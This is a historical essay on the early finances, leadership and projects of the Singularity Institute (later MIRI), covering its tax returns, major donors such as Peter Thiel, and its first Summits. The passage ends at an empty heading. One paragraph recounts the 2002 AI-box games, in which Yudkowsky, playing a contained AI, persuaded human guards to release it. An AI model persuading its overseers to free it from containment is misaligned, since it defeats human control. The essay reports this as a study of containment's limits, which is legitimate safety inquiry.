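# How the Singularity Institute survived on small donations, 2000 to 2013

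## The organization and the records of its money

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and is now based in Berkeley, California. In its first thirteen years, the institute began running a yearly conference on future technology, supported a community blog on reasoning and employed a handful of staff. Donations from individuals covered most of the cost.

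Unlike most research charities, the institute promised to build something rather than study it. Yudkowsky (2001) gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" in an April 2001 notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. He planned to do this with a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself and so grow more capable with each round. The institute described the Singularity on its website as the point at which technology produces smarter-than-human minds, which can then produce still smarter ones. The blogger Nova (2004) copied that passage in *The Singularity Institute*, along with a sentence describing a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

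MIRI's page about itself says that the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, and that between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realized that aligning them with human values would be a problem. The change was probably less clear-cut. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki that Issa Rice began, collects the statements of purpose from the institute's tax returns, and the one used from 2000 to 2006 was already "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". (Friendly AI was the institute's name for an artificial intelligence designed to keep goals that are good for people even as it improves itself.) From 2007 the institute wrote of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning a system not limited to a single task, and of fostering a research community around it. In 2010 it added the aim of improving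 humanity's chances of surviving future technologies in general. The 2013 statement gives the goal only as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has "a positive impact", though the means it lists still include building one, "as necessary".

Universities, government grants or endowments usually support work on a question this remote. The institute had none of these. Its website, as quoted in Timelines, described it as "funded solely by individual donors". An endowment would have produced investment income, but the institute's was five dollars in 2010, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, its entry in the database of charities' tax returns kept by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Total income that year was $914,898, of which 83 percent came from gifts and the rest from earnings from activities.

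The Singularity Institute lacked institutional backing, and its professional standing did not make up for this. In a February 2011 interview hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011), the charity evaluator GiveWell suggested to the institute that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance as conference speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. When Brandon Reinhart (2011) went through the institute's tax returns for *SIAI—An Examination*, he expected to find a broad base of small donations, but found that the investor Peter Thiel and several other big donors supplied the bulk of the revenue. The sums were small for a research institute. An organization that relies on so few donors can lose most of its income if two or three of them change their minds, but the institute survived.

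### Leaders and names

For its first three and a half years, the institute had no executive director. Yudkowsky signed as Research Fellow, and in April 2003 he wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed someone to run it. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and left in early 2009.

Michael Vassar followed Emerson, with the title of president. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (16 February 2009), he told donors and volunteers to contact him instead of Emerson. He came from an online music licensing firm, held a business degree, and had already helped arrange matching funds for the institute's 2007 fundraising campaign.

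Luke Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011 as an unpaid visiting fellow, became a paid researcher at the end of that summer, and became executive director in November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he says this was nine months after his first contact with the institute. Vassar kept the title of president for a time but gave up his salary to start a medical company. ProPublica lists him as an unpaid director in the organization's tax return for 2014. Muehlhauser stayed until 2015, when Nate Soares replaced him.

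The institute changed executive directors twice in the period up to 2013. Yudkowsky, whose ideas the donors were paying for, never held that post but stayed throughout. He is the only founder the tax returns still list, and the return for 2024 lists him as chair of the board and head researcher.

In early texts, the organization appears as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, SIAI or SingInst, and "Singularity Institute" became the everyday name. MIRI (2013) announced its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, under an agreement with Singularity University, which had just acquired the Singularity Summit.

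### How a public charity works

The institute was a nonprofit corporation under the law of Georgia, where it began, and a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such a corporation has no owners and must keep any surplus for its purposes. It pays no income tax on gifts, and donors may deduct what they give from their taxable income. A $10,000 gift therefore costs a donor who claims the deduction and pays tax at 30 percent only $7,000. Yudkowsky announced the exemption in a mailing list message on 8 April 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), and the institute began to take donations with that message.

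A board of directors has the final say over a charity's money and managers. Board members often serve without pay, as most of the institute's did in the years for which ProPublica names them. They need not be independent of the donors. One commenter under Reinhart's 2011 post, who evidently knew the institute firsthand, said its five board members were Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. If that is right, major donors held a majority of the board's votes.

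In return for the exemption, a charity reports every year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The main report is Form 990, a public return that covers income, spending, assets and officers' pay. Small charities may file a shorter version, the 990-EZ, and the smallest send only an electronic postcard to confirm that they still exist. The first page of the full form shows the year's totals beside the previous year's. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), for instance, lists contributions of $595,907 for 2024 and $1,200,992 for 2023. Outsiders find mistakes by checking consecutive returns against each other.

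Five terms recur in any account of such returns. The examples below belong to an invented bird society.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program revenue | Income earned from activities, as opposed to gifts | The society sells $20,000 of tickets to its annual lecture. |
| Net assets | What an organization owns minus what it owes at the end of a year | It has $70,000 in the bank and owes a printer $10,000, so its net assets are $60,000. |
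| Months of reserve | Year-end net assets divided by the next year's spending, times twelve | It goes on to spend $240,000, so the $60,000 was three months of reserve. |
| Matching drive | A campaign in which large donors promise to match other people's gifts up to a fixed sum | Two members promise to match up to $25,000; others give $18,000, and the society receives $36,000. |
| Donor concentration | The share of income that comes from the largest one or few donors | Two members give $120,000 of its $200,000 income, or 60 percent. |

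The institute's program revenue came almost entirely from tickets and sponsorship for its conference, the Singularity Summit. Months of reserve depends on the following year's spending, so managers could not have calculated it at the time. It also counts everything the organization owns as cash, which overstates the reserves of a charity that holds equipment or unpaid pledges.

### How far to trust the records

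The series of returns is unusually complete. US law requires a charity to make each return available to the public for only three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to a return for every year from 2000, including years when the institute was almost unknown. ProPublica has copies from 2001 onward but has extracted the figures only for 2010 onward. For earlier years, readers have to find the figures in the documents or rely on someone who has.

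In most cases that person is Reinhart, who had no affiliation with the institute and had never given it money. In 2011 he downloaded the returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied them into a spreadsheet. He said he wanted to help other people decide whether to donate. He was not entirely neutral at the start, because he had already pledged to pay for one person's place at a rationality training camp. By the end he was not neutral, because the work had persuaded him to give more, and he wrote that he could not hide this. His arithmetic is still easy to check, and he published the findings that had surprised him. By his own account, he had wrongly guessed that the institute lost money, that its conference lost money and that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000.

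Reinhart found two errors in the filings. The 2004 return gives a year-end balance of $32,445.76, but its other lines add up to $32,450.41. He reports the gap as $4.86, though these figures differ by $4.65. The institute also opened its 2006 return with a balance of $95,105, although the previous return implied $165,284. The difference of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 that the institute had estimated for one line of program costs in 2005, and Reinhart suspected that someone had failed to carry those costs through the form properly. He concluded that no money was missing, because the balances in later returns were as expected. That is a reasonable inference from the totals, though not a substitute for an audit.

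The 2009 tax return lists Yudkowsky's pay at about $95,000, which looks like a raise. He told Reinhart that his salary had stayed roughly level since 2008, but the payroll company had paid his first month's salary for 2010 within the 2009 tax year. Reinhart pointed out that the 2010 return should then show one month's less pay, which is the right way to test the explanation.

The detail also varies from year to year with the form the institute filed. It filed the short form, the 990-EZ, for 2002 to 2004, the full form for 2005 to 2007, the short form again for 2008 and the full one for 2009. The institute was growing, but a change in the IRS's filing rules let it return to the short form for 2008. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Series*, only organizations with receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 could file the 990-EZ for 2007. The IRS then redesigned the full form and, to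 give charities time to adapt, required it for 2008 only from those with more than $1 million in receipts or $2.5 million in assets. The receipts limit fell to $500,000 for 2009 and to $200,000 from 2010. The records are therefore less detailed for 2008, the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which Reinhart found a deficit.

The tax returns also become available late. A return is due four and a half months after the year ends, and the IRS allows six more months on request, according to its *Exempt organization annual filing requirements overview*. Reinhart, writing in 2011, had to piece together the gifts of 2010 from the institute's donor page and conversations with its members. As far as the public record shows, no outside accountant checked the early figures. The accountants' reports that MIRI posts begin with 2012, and those for 2012 to 2015 are reviews, which are less thorough than the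 audits of later years.

Donor concentration is the hardest thing to measure, because a public charity does not have to disclose who gave. Reinhart could name some large donors only because the institute had itemized several years of major gifts in its 2009 return. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime totals for people who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to appear. Those totals include matching funds released by each donor's gifts, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. The same page counts 4,813 contributors over the organization's history but gives no breakdown by year, so it is little help in estimating how many people gave in a particular year, such as 2005.

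Nearly everything known about motives and quarrels comes from blog posts, interviews and forum comments rather than the returns. Most of these come from staff, donors or people who wanted to be one or the other. In his video answers, Muehlhauser is candid about staff turnover and the scarcity of journal papers, but he is also recruiting, and he repeats his email address. Someone has also changed the institute's name in its own archive. In the posted text of Vassar's greeting from February 2009, he calls himself "President of MIRI", four years before the institute took that name. The edit is harmless, but it means that old posts on the site are not reliable evidence of their original wording. For the early years, copies that other people kept, such as Nova's blog post or the mailing-list archives, are more reliable.

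### Survival, good work and influence

The institute's survival, the quality of its work and its influence are separate matters that require different evidence, so its long life doesn't show whether its ideas were right.

The returns show that the institute survived. They run from 2000 to 2024 without a gap, and at the end of 2024 MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million. They show almost nothing about the quality of its work, since a return records spending on a researcher's salary but not whether the research was any good. Journal publication, the usual academic measure, is also awkward to apply because the institute largely declined to be judged by it. Muehlhauser argued in his video that journals impose delays of four months to two years and reject work that sounds strange, and that blog posts reached more readers anyway. His argument has some merit, but an organization whose papers journals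 did not want could be expected to make it too, and only qualified outsiders can judge which explanation fits the institute.

An influential charity may have persuaded many people of something false, or started a field that then went where its founders did not want it to go. MIRI now claims a central role in building the field of AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what people want, and writes on the same page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". MIRI is a partisan source for both claims, although its admission of failure is less self-serving than its claim of influence.

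Counts of academic mentions can mislead, although they look more neutral. Timelines tabulates how often the phrase "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" appears in Google Scholar each year. It appears no more than seven times in any year through 2012, then 29 times in 2013 and 138 times in 2020. The search covers only the name adopted in 2013, so it would miss a 2008 paper that cited the Singularity Institute by its name at the time.

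## Founding, first funders and first projects, 2000 to 2004

Yudkowsky was looking for allies and money well before he had an institute. He had no degree and was largely self-taught. Most people who knew of him were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, and they knew him from mailing lists such as Extropians. In March 1999 he started his own list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Its launch page, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), invited members to pool their time, brains, influence and money, and to use the list to ask for investment. On January 1, 2000, he sent three mailing lists *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which covered the technologies and resources the project would need and proposed an institution to carry it out.

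Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, where both had been for years. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article from that year, gives this account. Both men believed that, with enough money and effort, people could build an AI within a few decades that could improve its own design. They set up the institute in Atlanta, Georgia, with Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel).

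The Wikipedia article gives 22 July 2000 as the founding date, but the institute's own website, as quoted on Timelines, gives 27 July as the day the three founders incorporated it. The later date is more likely for the legal founding, because 22 July was a Saturday and a state office is unlikely to have processed the papers that day. The founders may have agreed on the project a few days before incorporating it.

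Incorporation quickly changed the plan, and by September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. He had imagined starting an AI industry to bring about the Singularity, but he added a note that this might now be unnecessary. The institute would instead try to design the AI itself, beginning with one person working on theory. This was far cheaper, and the founders could pay for it themselves.

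### What the Atkinses paid for

Six days after the incorporation, Yudkowsky (2000) asked a mailing list how the institute should pay him, in a message titled *Research Fellowship rules?*. Several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if possible, so he planned to take a fellowship until there was a team of programmers to hire. He didn't know whether he would have to file a tax-withholding form, pay his taxes quarterly or deduct his own health insurance, and asked anyone who had done the paperwork to write to him.

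The Atkinses funded Yudkowsky's fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. He later guessed that replacing both would take about $32,000 a year, which implies the housing was worth around $8,000. If the payments began at the full rate in August 2000 and continued until the couple stopped in the autumn of 2002, they totaled about $54,000. The institute could not take donations from the public until it received its tax exemption in April 2001, so the founders' money was presumably all it had for its first eight months.

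Reinhart found in the tax returns that the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research and did not report a salary for him until 2006. According to the returns, no public funds went into the grants, because he was both an officer of the institute and its researcher.

"Public funds" probably meant general donations from the public rather than government money, which the institute did not have. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in a November message, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, that he could be paid only from gifts that the donor had specifically released for the fellowship. The law did not require this. The institute had adopted the rule because he was a director, and it protected ordinary donors by preventing a board member from voting to pay himself with their money.

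The institute's only researcher was about to run out of money, but its own rule barred it from paying him from the main fund. Brian Atkins wrote in the same exchange that this fund had accumulated donations and was still growing, and the 2002 return shows a surplus.

### Cheap projects

The institute had one person on a fellowship, and its first product was a written work on Friendly AI. In April 2001 the Foresight Institute (2001) published Yudkowsky's invitation to academics and futurists to comment on a draft. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), appeared on 15 June. This book-length work describes the design features and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. Much of it concerns how far an AI's psychology would differ from a person's, and Yudkowsky argued that designers could decide many of those differences. In his view, an AI would have no built-in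 arrogance or urge to compete, but it would also lack empathy unless someone put it there.

The institute issued a shorter set of guidelines at the same time, modeled on the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, transhumanists and futurists received the book warmly, though both the audience and the source were friendly to the institute. Two years later, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin sent two mailing lists a detailed critique of the guidelines. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) called it a fundamental error to overlook the role of politics in making AI safe. The institute proposed to solve the problem by design, and Hibbard objected that a good design does not determine who builds AI or under what rules.

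The institute's first attempt to produce software was Flare, a planned programming language suited to writing a seed AI, the self-improving program that the institute hoped to create. Its design borrowed features from at least eight existing languages, including Python, Java and Haskell. In July 2001 the board chose a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the project. In his acceptance, which Yudkowsky forwarded in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), Myshkin said he looked forward to working with the programmers and volunteers in the open-source effort.

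According to the Wikipedia article, the institute quietly shelved Flare in less than a year, after deciding that inventing a language for the job only showed ignorance of the underlying theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both can be true if work stopped in 2002 and the announcement came later. The stated reason is candid and fits what the institute did next, which was to return to theory and postpone the programming. Flare relied on volunteers, so the institute had no paid programmers to dismiss when it gave up the project.

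The theory did not hold up much better. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky released in April 2002 as a chapter for a planned academic book, was the institute's most detailed public account of how to build an AI. Two years later the institute was still developing its design from that paper and described the result as close to completion. Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal website that he no longer considered the theory useful for building an AI. At that point the book was still unpublished and due in late 2006. Even in Yudkowsky's view, then, the first four years had produced little for donors who had paid for a design.

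SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in February 2000, outlasted the software. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how disturbing people find an idea about the future. Members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, and the institute used the list for announcements and recruiting. The list was also the setting for an experiment that cost nothing, which tested some people's belief that an AI would be safe if its makers kept it on sealed hardware and only talked to it. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of such an AI and tried to persuade another person, acting as its guard, to let it out. He succeeded both times. Two games are a small sample, but they showed that a human could persuade someone who had agreed to play the guard to release the AI.

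Volunteers did much of the remaining work. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002, and a mailing list for volunteers started in October. By the spring of 2004 they were meeting in a chat room every Sunday evening to plan. In the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the new director, Tyler Emerson, thanked nine volunteers by name and credited them with the previous two months' progress. He also asked for designers, writers and promoters for a website criticizing Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July. The site opened two days before the film. Slashdot, a popular technology site, linked to it, giving the institute publicity that would have cost more from a public relations firm than several months of its researcher's pay.

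### From speed to safety

The case for hurrying was that smarter-than-human minds could cure diseases and end poverty, so more people would die with each year of delay. That argument works only if those minds would want to help. According to Timelines' summary of his own later account, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which he called his "naturalistic awakening". Greater intelligence would make a machine better at achieving its goals without making it care about people. On that view, building one quickly without knowing how to set its goals could be worse than never building one.

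The institute's documents show that the change was gradual. In 2001 the institute treated safety as one component of a machine it expected to build, and when Yudkowsky announced its tax exemption to the Foresight Institute's readers, he added that it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". By November 2002 he was writing as if the Singularity were approaching with or without him. He worried that enormous computing power might arrive around 2010 and that someone would then need a complete theory of Friendly AI immediately.

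The institute made its firmest statement on safety in the May 2004 bulletin. Emerson wrote that it would not start any project that might endanger humanity's survival until it had been proven that the result would be good for everyone. Safety, which had been a component of the design, was now a condition for starting work. The institute still wanted speed as well, though it put safety first. One reason the same bulletin gave for choosing AI over other technologies was that advancing AI would "accelerate the singularity".

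This decision also affected the institute's finances, whether or not anyone intended it to. A software project needed a team, which the institute could not afford, while research on the theory needed only one person with housing. The institute now had a principled reason to stay at a size it could afford, but donors no longer had a date by which they could expect a result.

### The Atkinses stop paying

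On 7 November 2002, Brian Atkins told the mailing list that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially. He blamed a long series of personal financial problems and stressed that their opinion of the institute had not changed. Both stayed on the board.

Yudkowsky then said that one of the institute's earlier major donors had given enough to continue the fellowship for four months, through February 2003, and that he had some savings. If no one came forward, he would work full-time until his savings ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him energy for some research. He said he would count that as a failure, because the work could not realistically be done part-time.

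In his appeal, he wrote that most large foundations defined their interests too narrowly to fund the institute, took many months to decide, and had committees full of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought a small foundation controlled by one or two founders was a better prospect, and that individuals were the most likely source of all. This was partly an excuse for not having foundation money, but it was also a good forecast. Individuals could decide quickly and had no colleagues to convince, and they did go on to fund the institute.

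Hal Finney (2002), another member of the list, replied under the same subject line with advice that many funders would have endorsed. He told Yudkowsky to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals and set new ones for the next 12 to 24 months. Finney also urged him to get a degree, since credentials often mattered more than good ideas in being taken seriously.

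Yudkowsky refused to go to university. In *The nature of academia* (2002) he pointed to Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, who had earned a doctorate and, in Yudkowsky's view, gained almost nothing from it. The people who had mocked nanotechnology without doing the calculations kept mocking it. He argued that the problem would be worse in AI, because the field had so little experimental evidence that people settled disputes by reputation. He thought the institute could win the argument only by building a working AI, and could recruit someone with a doctorate if one ever proved useful.

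Yudkowsky's argument against getting a degree is more convincing about skeptics than about funders. Drexler's experience may show that a degree doesn't win over determined opponents, but a credential is one simple way to reassure a funder who is merely unsure. By declining to get one, Yudkowsky limited the institute to donors willing to judge the ideas for themselves. His reply also passed over Finney's other suggestion, a list of goals and accomplishments, which would have taken an afternoon rather than the four to eight years needed for a degree.

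The institute must have found money to get through the immediate crisis, because its returns show further grants to Yudkowsky in 2003 and 2004. On 30 April 2003, two months after the stopgap money was due to run out, he posted an update to SL4 saying that he wanted an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. Finding a director took almost a year. In May 2004 the institute was still looking for programmers, which it described as a top priority, and had two confirmed members of its development team, including Yudkowsky.

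### How little money there was

Reinhart's figures show a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2004, so the institute's balances at the end of 2001, 2002 and 2003 should all have been lower than the roughly $32,450 it held at the end of 2004. If the 2007 limit for the short return already applied, the institute took in less than $100,000 in each year from 2002 to 2004.

The 2005 Wikipedia article says that funding had doubled every year up to 2002, which it calls the institute's best year yet. That may be accurate, but it is less significant than it seems, because the first year lasted only five months and had no public donations, and the main funders withdrew in the last.

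In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson printed each donor's name and gift for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each, and two others made single gifts of $200. If every monthly donor paid in both months, the total was $9,160. Evans gave 76 percent of that, so donations were still extremely concentrated a year and a half after the Atkinses had stopped paying.

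Emerson also began to organize fundraising. The bulletin announced a drive in which major donors would match up to $10,000 of other people's gifts, with all the money going toward what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. At the time he had one pledge, of $2,000. The drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000, well above the $20,000 the original plan could have produced. The institute ended the year with slightly less than $35,000, so without the drive, the same spending would have left its balance close to zero.

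The record is too patchy to prove that donors stayed through the change of mission. The Atkinses stopped giving during the change, but they said the reason was money, and they remained directors. The unnamed donor who rescued the fellowship in November 2002 had given before. In 2004 the institute told donors plainly that it would not start building yet, and some of the people who gave that year kept giving for decades. MIRI's April 2026 list of contributors shows $639,196 from Evans, $67,851 from Rauhala and $44,100 from Jason Joachim, who was giving $150 a month in 2004. These totals include matching funds. Evans and Rauhala still count as recent supporters. The list does not include the Atkinses, and it cannot identify anyone who wanted a fast Singularity, lost interest around 2002 and left.

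The institute survived these years mostly because it needed so little money. It had one paid researcher on $24,000 a year, who at first had free housing. Volunteers did most of the other work, and there were no programmers to support. When the Atkinses withdrew, the corporation was in little danger, because its main fund was intact and its legal existence cost almost nothing. But Yudkowsky might have taken a job, leaving the institute to exist only on paper. A single donor prevented this with a few thousand dollars. Small regular gifts could not have done so, because the five monthly donors of 2004 gave a total of $3,360 a year, enough for about seven weeks of the old fellowship.

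## Peter Thiel, the move to California and the first conferences, 2004 to 2008

Tyler Emerson became executive director on 4 March 2004, with the job of running the institute and raising money. In the May bulletin, he described his focus as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. A month after Emerson started, the institute made Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, its advocacy director. His role was to speak at conferences, contact other groups and write about the institute for a wider audience. With the two appointments, Yudkowsky could leave management, fundraising and advocacy to others.

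The institute cannot have paid its new managers much at first. It probably took in less than $100,000 in 2004, and it had promised the money from that summer's matching drive to Yudkowsky. Reinhart found that officers' pay jumped in 2006, when the tax returns first reported all of it as salary.

Emerson later explained in a blog comment that his strategy was to build up knowledge, contacts, public awareness and legitimacy first, then use them to hire and fund "extremely gifted researchers". This reversed the order Yudkowsky had defended in 2002, when he argued that only a working AI would win the institute respect. It also let donors judge the institute's progress within a year, by whether it had held a conference or hired someone.

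### The move to California

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines. Emerson, Anissimov and Yudkowsky all lived in the region that year. The institute's mailing address was a post office box in Palo Alto, which it was still using in 2007. It remained a Georgia corporation.

Palo Alto is next to Stanford University and in the middle of Silicon Valley, where many people had recently made fortunes from software. Some of them already took ideas about accelerating technology seriously. In 2005, the institute gave a talk at Stanford on AI and threats to human survival.

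The move did not immediately bring in large gifts. That August, the institute offered a signed copy of Ray Kurzweil's forthcoming book *The Singularity Is Near* to anyone who gave $200. Kurzweil, an inventor, was the best-known writer on the Singularity. He would add $200 of his own for each of the first five donors, up to a total of $1,000 (Emerson, 2005, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*). Four months later, a different backer offered $100,000.

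### Thiel's matching drive

Peter Thiel had cofounded the payment company PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and now ran Clarium Capital, a San Francisco hedge fund. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he matched other donors' gifts to the institute, up to $100,000. They gave the full $100,000, so the drive raised $200,000. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the drive closed.

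The institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, a second full-time research fellow and helping to put on a conference at Stanford, according to a 2011 copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*. At Yudkowsky's original rate of $24,000 a year, $200,000 would have paid for more than eight years of his fellowship. The $100,000 from other donors is more impressive than Thiel's half because it was nearly three times what the whole 2004 drive had raised.

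The drive's effect on any one year's income is hard to isolate because it began twelve days before the end of one tax year and finished in the next. The institute's finances were already improving in 2005. It began that year with $32,450 and the next with $95,105, a surplus of almost $63,000, if the lower of the two conflicting balances in the returns is right. Some of the surplus may have come from donors who answered Thiel's offer before New Year. The institute also switched to the full tax return for 2005, which suggests that its receipts had passed the $100,000 limit for the short one.

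The change lasted beyond the drive. Reinhart found that gifts had risen steadily, with a marked, regular increase beginning in 2006 that he attributed to new large donors. In 2007 three people gave $323,000 between them. If the institute did take in less than $100,000 in 2004, its income more than tripled in three years. The returns do not show how much of the increase came from Thiel's example, and Reinhart had to rely on a conversation with the institute for Thiel's own gift in 2006.

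Contemporaries thought Thiel's name helped the institute at least as much as his money. The longevity blog Fight Aging!, in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), credited Emerson with turning a personal venture into a professional advocacy group. It called Thiel's support the culmination of that change and said it would carry great weight with other wealthy people, who respected his judgment as an investor. Emerson wrote in to say that he had not won Thiel over by himself. He said Thiel got involved partly because the institute's vision and objectives had impressed him, and especially because of Yudkowsky's work.

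Emerson's explanation is plausible, though a modest director might have said the same thing out of courtesy. Kurzweil's book was already publicizing the Singularity, so Thiel had no need to pay for that, but he could find work like Yudkowsky's on Friendly AI almost nowhere else. Emerson probably helped by giving Thiel an organization he could support without embarrassment, with a manager, a matching drive and a plan for the money.

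The institute's public statements no longer matched its work. In the comments under the same post, a reader quoted the institute's website, which still gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Prospective donors could still read this two years after the institute had promised not to start building until it had proof of safety. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that the reader would understand the institute better by replacing "singularity" with "Friendly AI". He was not confident that the outcome would be good.

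Thiel's support, though large for the institute, was small for him. In September 2006, he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on postponing aging, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). That was 35 times his first gift to the institute. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) described the two charities as sharing major donors, volunteers and supporters, and they sought money from many of the same people. This overlap introduced the institute to people who already supported unusual causes, but it also meant competing for their donations.

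### The pledge and the payment of 2007

By the spring of 2007, Kurzweil had joined the institute's board of directors. On 10 May, the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge to pay for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". The popular blog Boing Boing reported it in *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), which said Thiel was backing the challenge. The item came from a correspondent named Tyler, presumably Emerson.

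Some later accounts say that Thiel put up half of the $400,000. The tax filings attribute much less to him. Reinhart lists these large gifts for 2007:

| Donor | Gift | Share of the three gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $125,000 | 39 percent |
| Robert Zahra | $123,000 | 38 percent |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | 23 percent |

The wording of the challenge explains most of the difference. Fight Aging! reprinted a statement by a backer, evidently Thiel, who had "pledged $200,000 in matching funds". He would add $50,000 if other donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. It is therefore accurate to say that he pledged half of $400,000, though he owed the full sum only if other people gave enough.

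The most likely explanation is that the challenge fell short and Thiel paid in proportion, releasing $125,000 of his $200,000. Timelines records that donors matched the whole of the 2006 offer but has no entry for the 2007 result, which is consistent with a drive that missed its target. Thiel may instead have paid part of the money in 2008, or through a company that the filing did not group with his personal gifts. None of these possibilities supports adding $200,000 to his total for 2007.

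In its announcement, the institute thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. Zahra and Cartmell may have been the others, and in that case the three men together supplied 81 percent of the fund. But Zahra or Cartmell could just as easily have been giving in response to the match.

With three large donors, the institute was safer than it had been in 2004, when Edwin Evans gave about three-quarters of the donations received over two months. Thiel and Zahra gave almost the same amount, so the institute would have struggled without either of them but survived. Their gifts still made up most of the institute's support from the public, and all three men could stop giving at any time.

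### The first three Summits

The Singularity Summit began as a free one-day event at Stanford, hosted by the university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds, language and computers. The institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Kurzweil's website and Thiel's Clarium Capital, according to the press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Emerson insisted at the time that it was a Stanford event. Two years later, the Summit's own publicity listed its founders as Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel, while MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists them as MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel. Neither list includes Stanford, which gave the conference its first venue and much of its initial respectability.

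The institute organized the next two itself.

| Year | Date and place | Entry | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford Memorial Auditorium | Free | Ray Kurzweil; the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | $50 | The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks; Peter Norvig, director of research at Google; the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro |
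| 2008 | 25 October, Montgomery Theater, San Jose | Paid registration | Kurzweil; Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner; the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky; Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of the Singularity |

According to Wikipedia, 1,300 people attended the 2006 Summit. Thiel moderated, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. The organizers acknowledged that some people thought the Singularity unlikely, dangerous or undesirable. They asked speakers to address different questions, such as whether superintelligence would reduce other threats to human survival (Bostrom) and how far AI still was from human skills (Thrun). Yudkowsky spoke about how to shape the outcome of the Singularity for humanity's benefit, which was the institute's main interest.

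In 2007 the summit's theme narrowed to AI and the future of humanity. Emerson wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) that he had created the conference because only a small group of scientists knew the central issues. He believed that people had a brief chance to influence how advanced AI turned out. Seventeen speakers were due to appear, with Thiel as master of ceremonies. The magazine Reason recalled in *'Technology Is at the Center'* that Thiel also held a launch party for perhaps a hundred guests at his San Francisco home. The party gave the institute's staff an evening with wealthy and well-connected people whom they would have struggled to invite themselves.

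The 2008 program was broader and had more famous names. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, the press release that Fox (2008) posted to the institute's old mailing list, states that the purpose was to build "a visionary community" around long-term issues that could transform the world. The 21 people on the program included a television business reporter, the founder of a website about how things work and the head of a foundation that offers prizes for inventions. Kurzweil and Thiel, who sat on the institute's board of directors and board of advisors respectively, were also included, but only two of the institute's researchers were, Yudkowsky and the research director, Ben Goertzel. The conference was becoming attractive to people who had no particular interest in Friendly AI, which made it easier to sell but less useful for recruiting researchers.

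#### What the conferences cost

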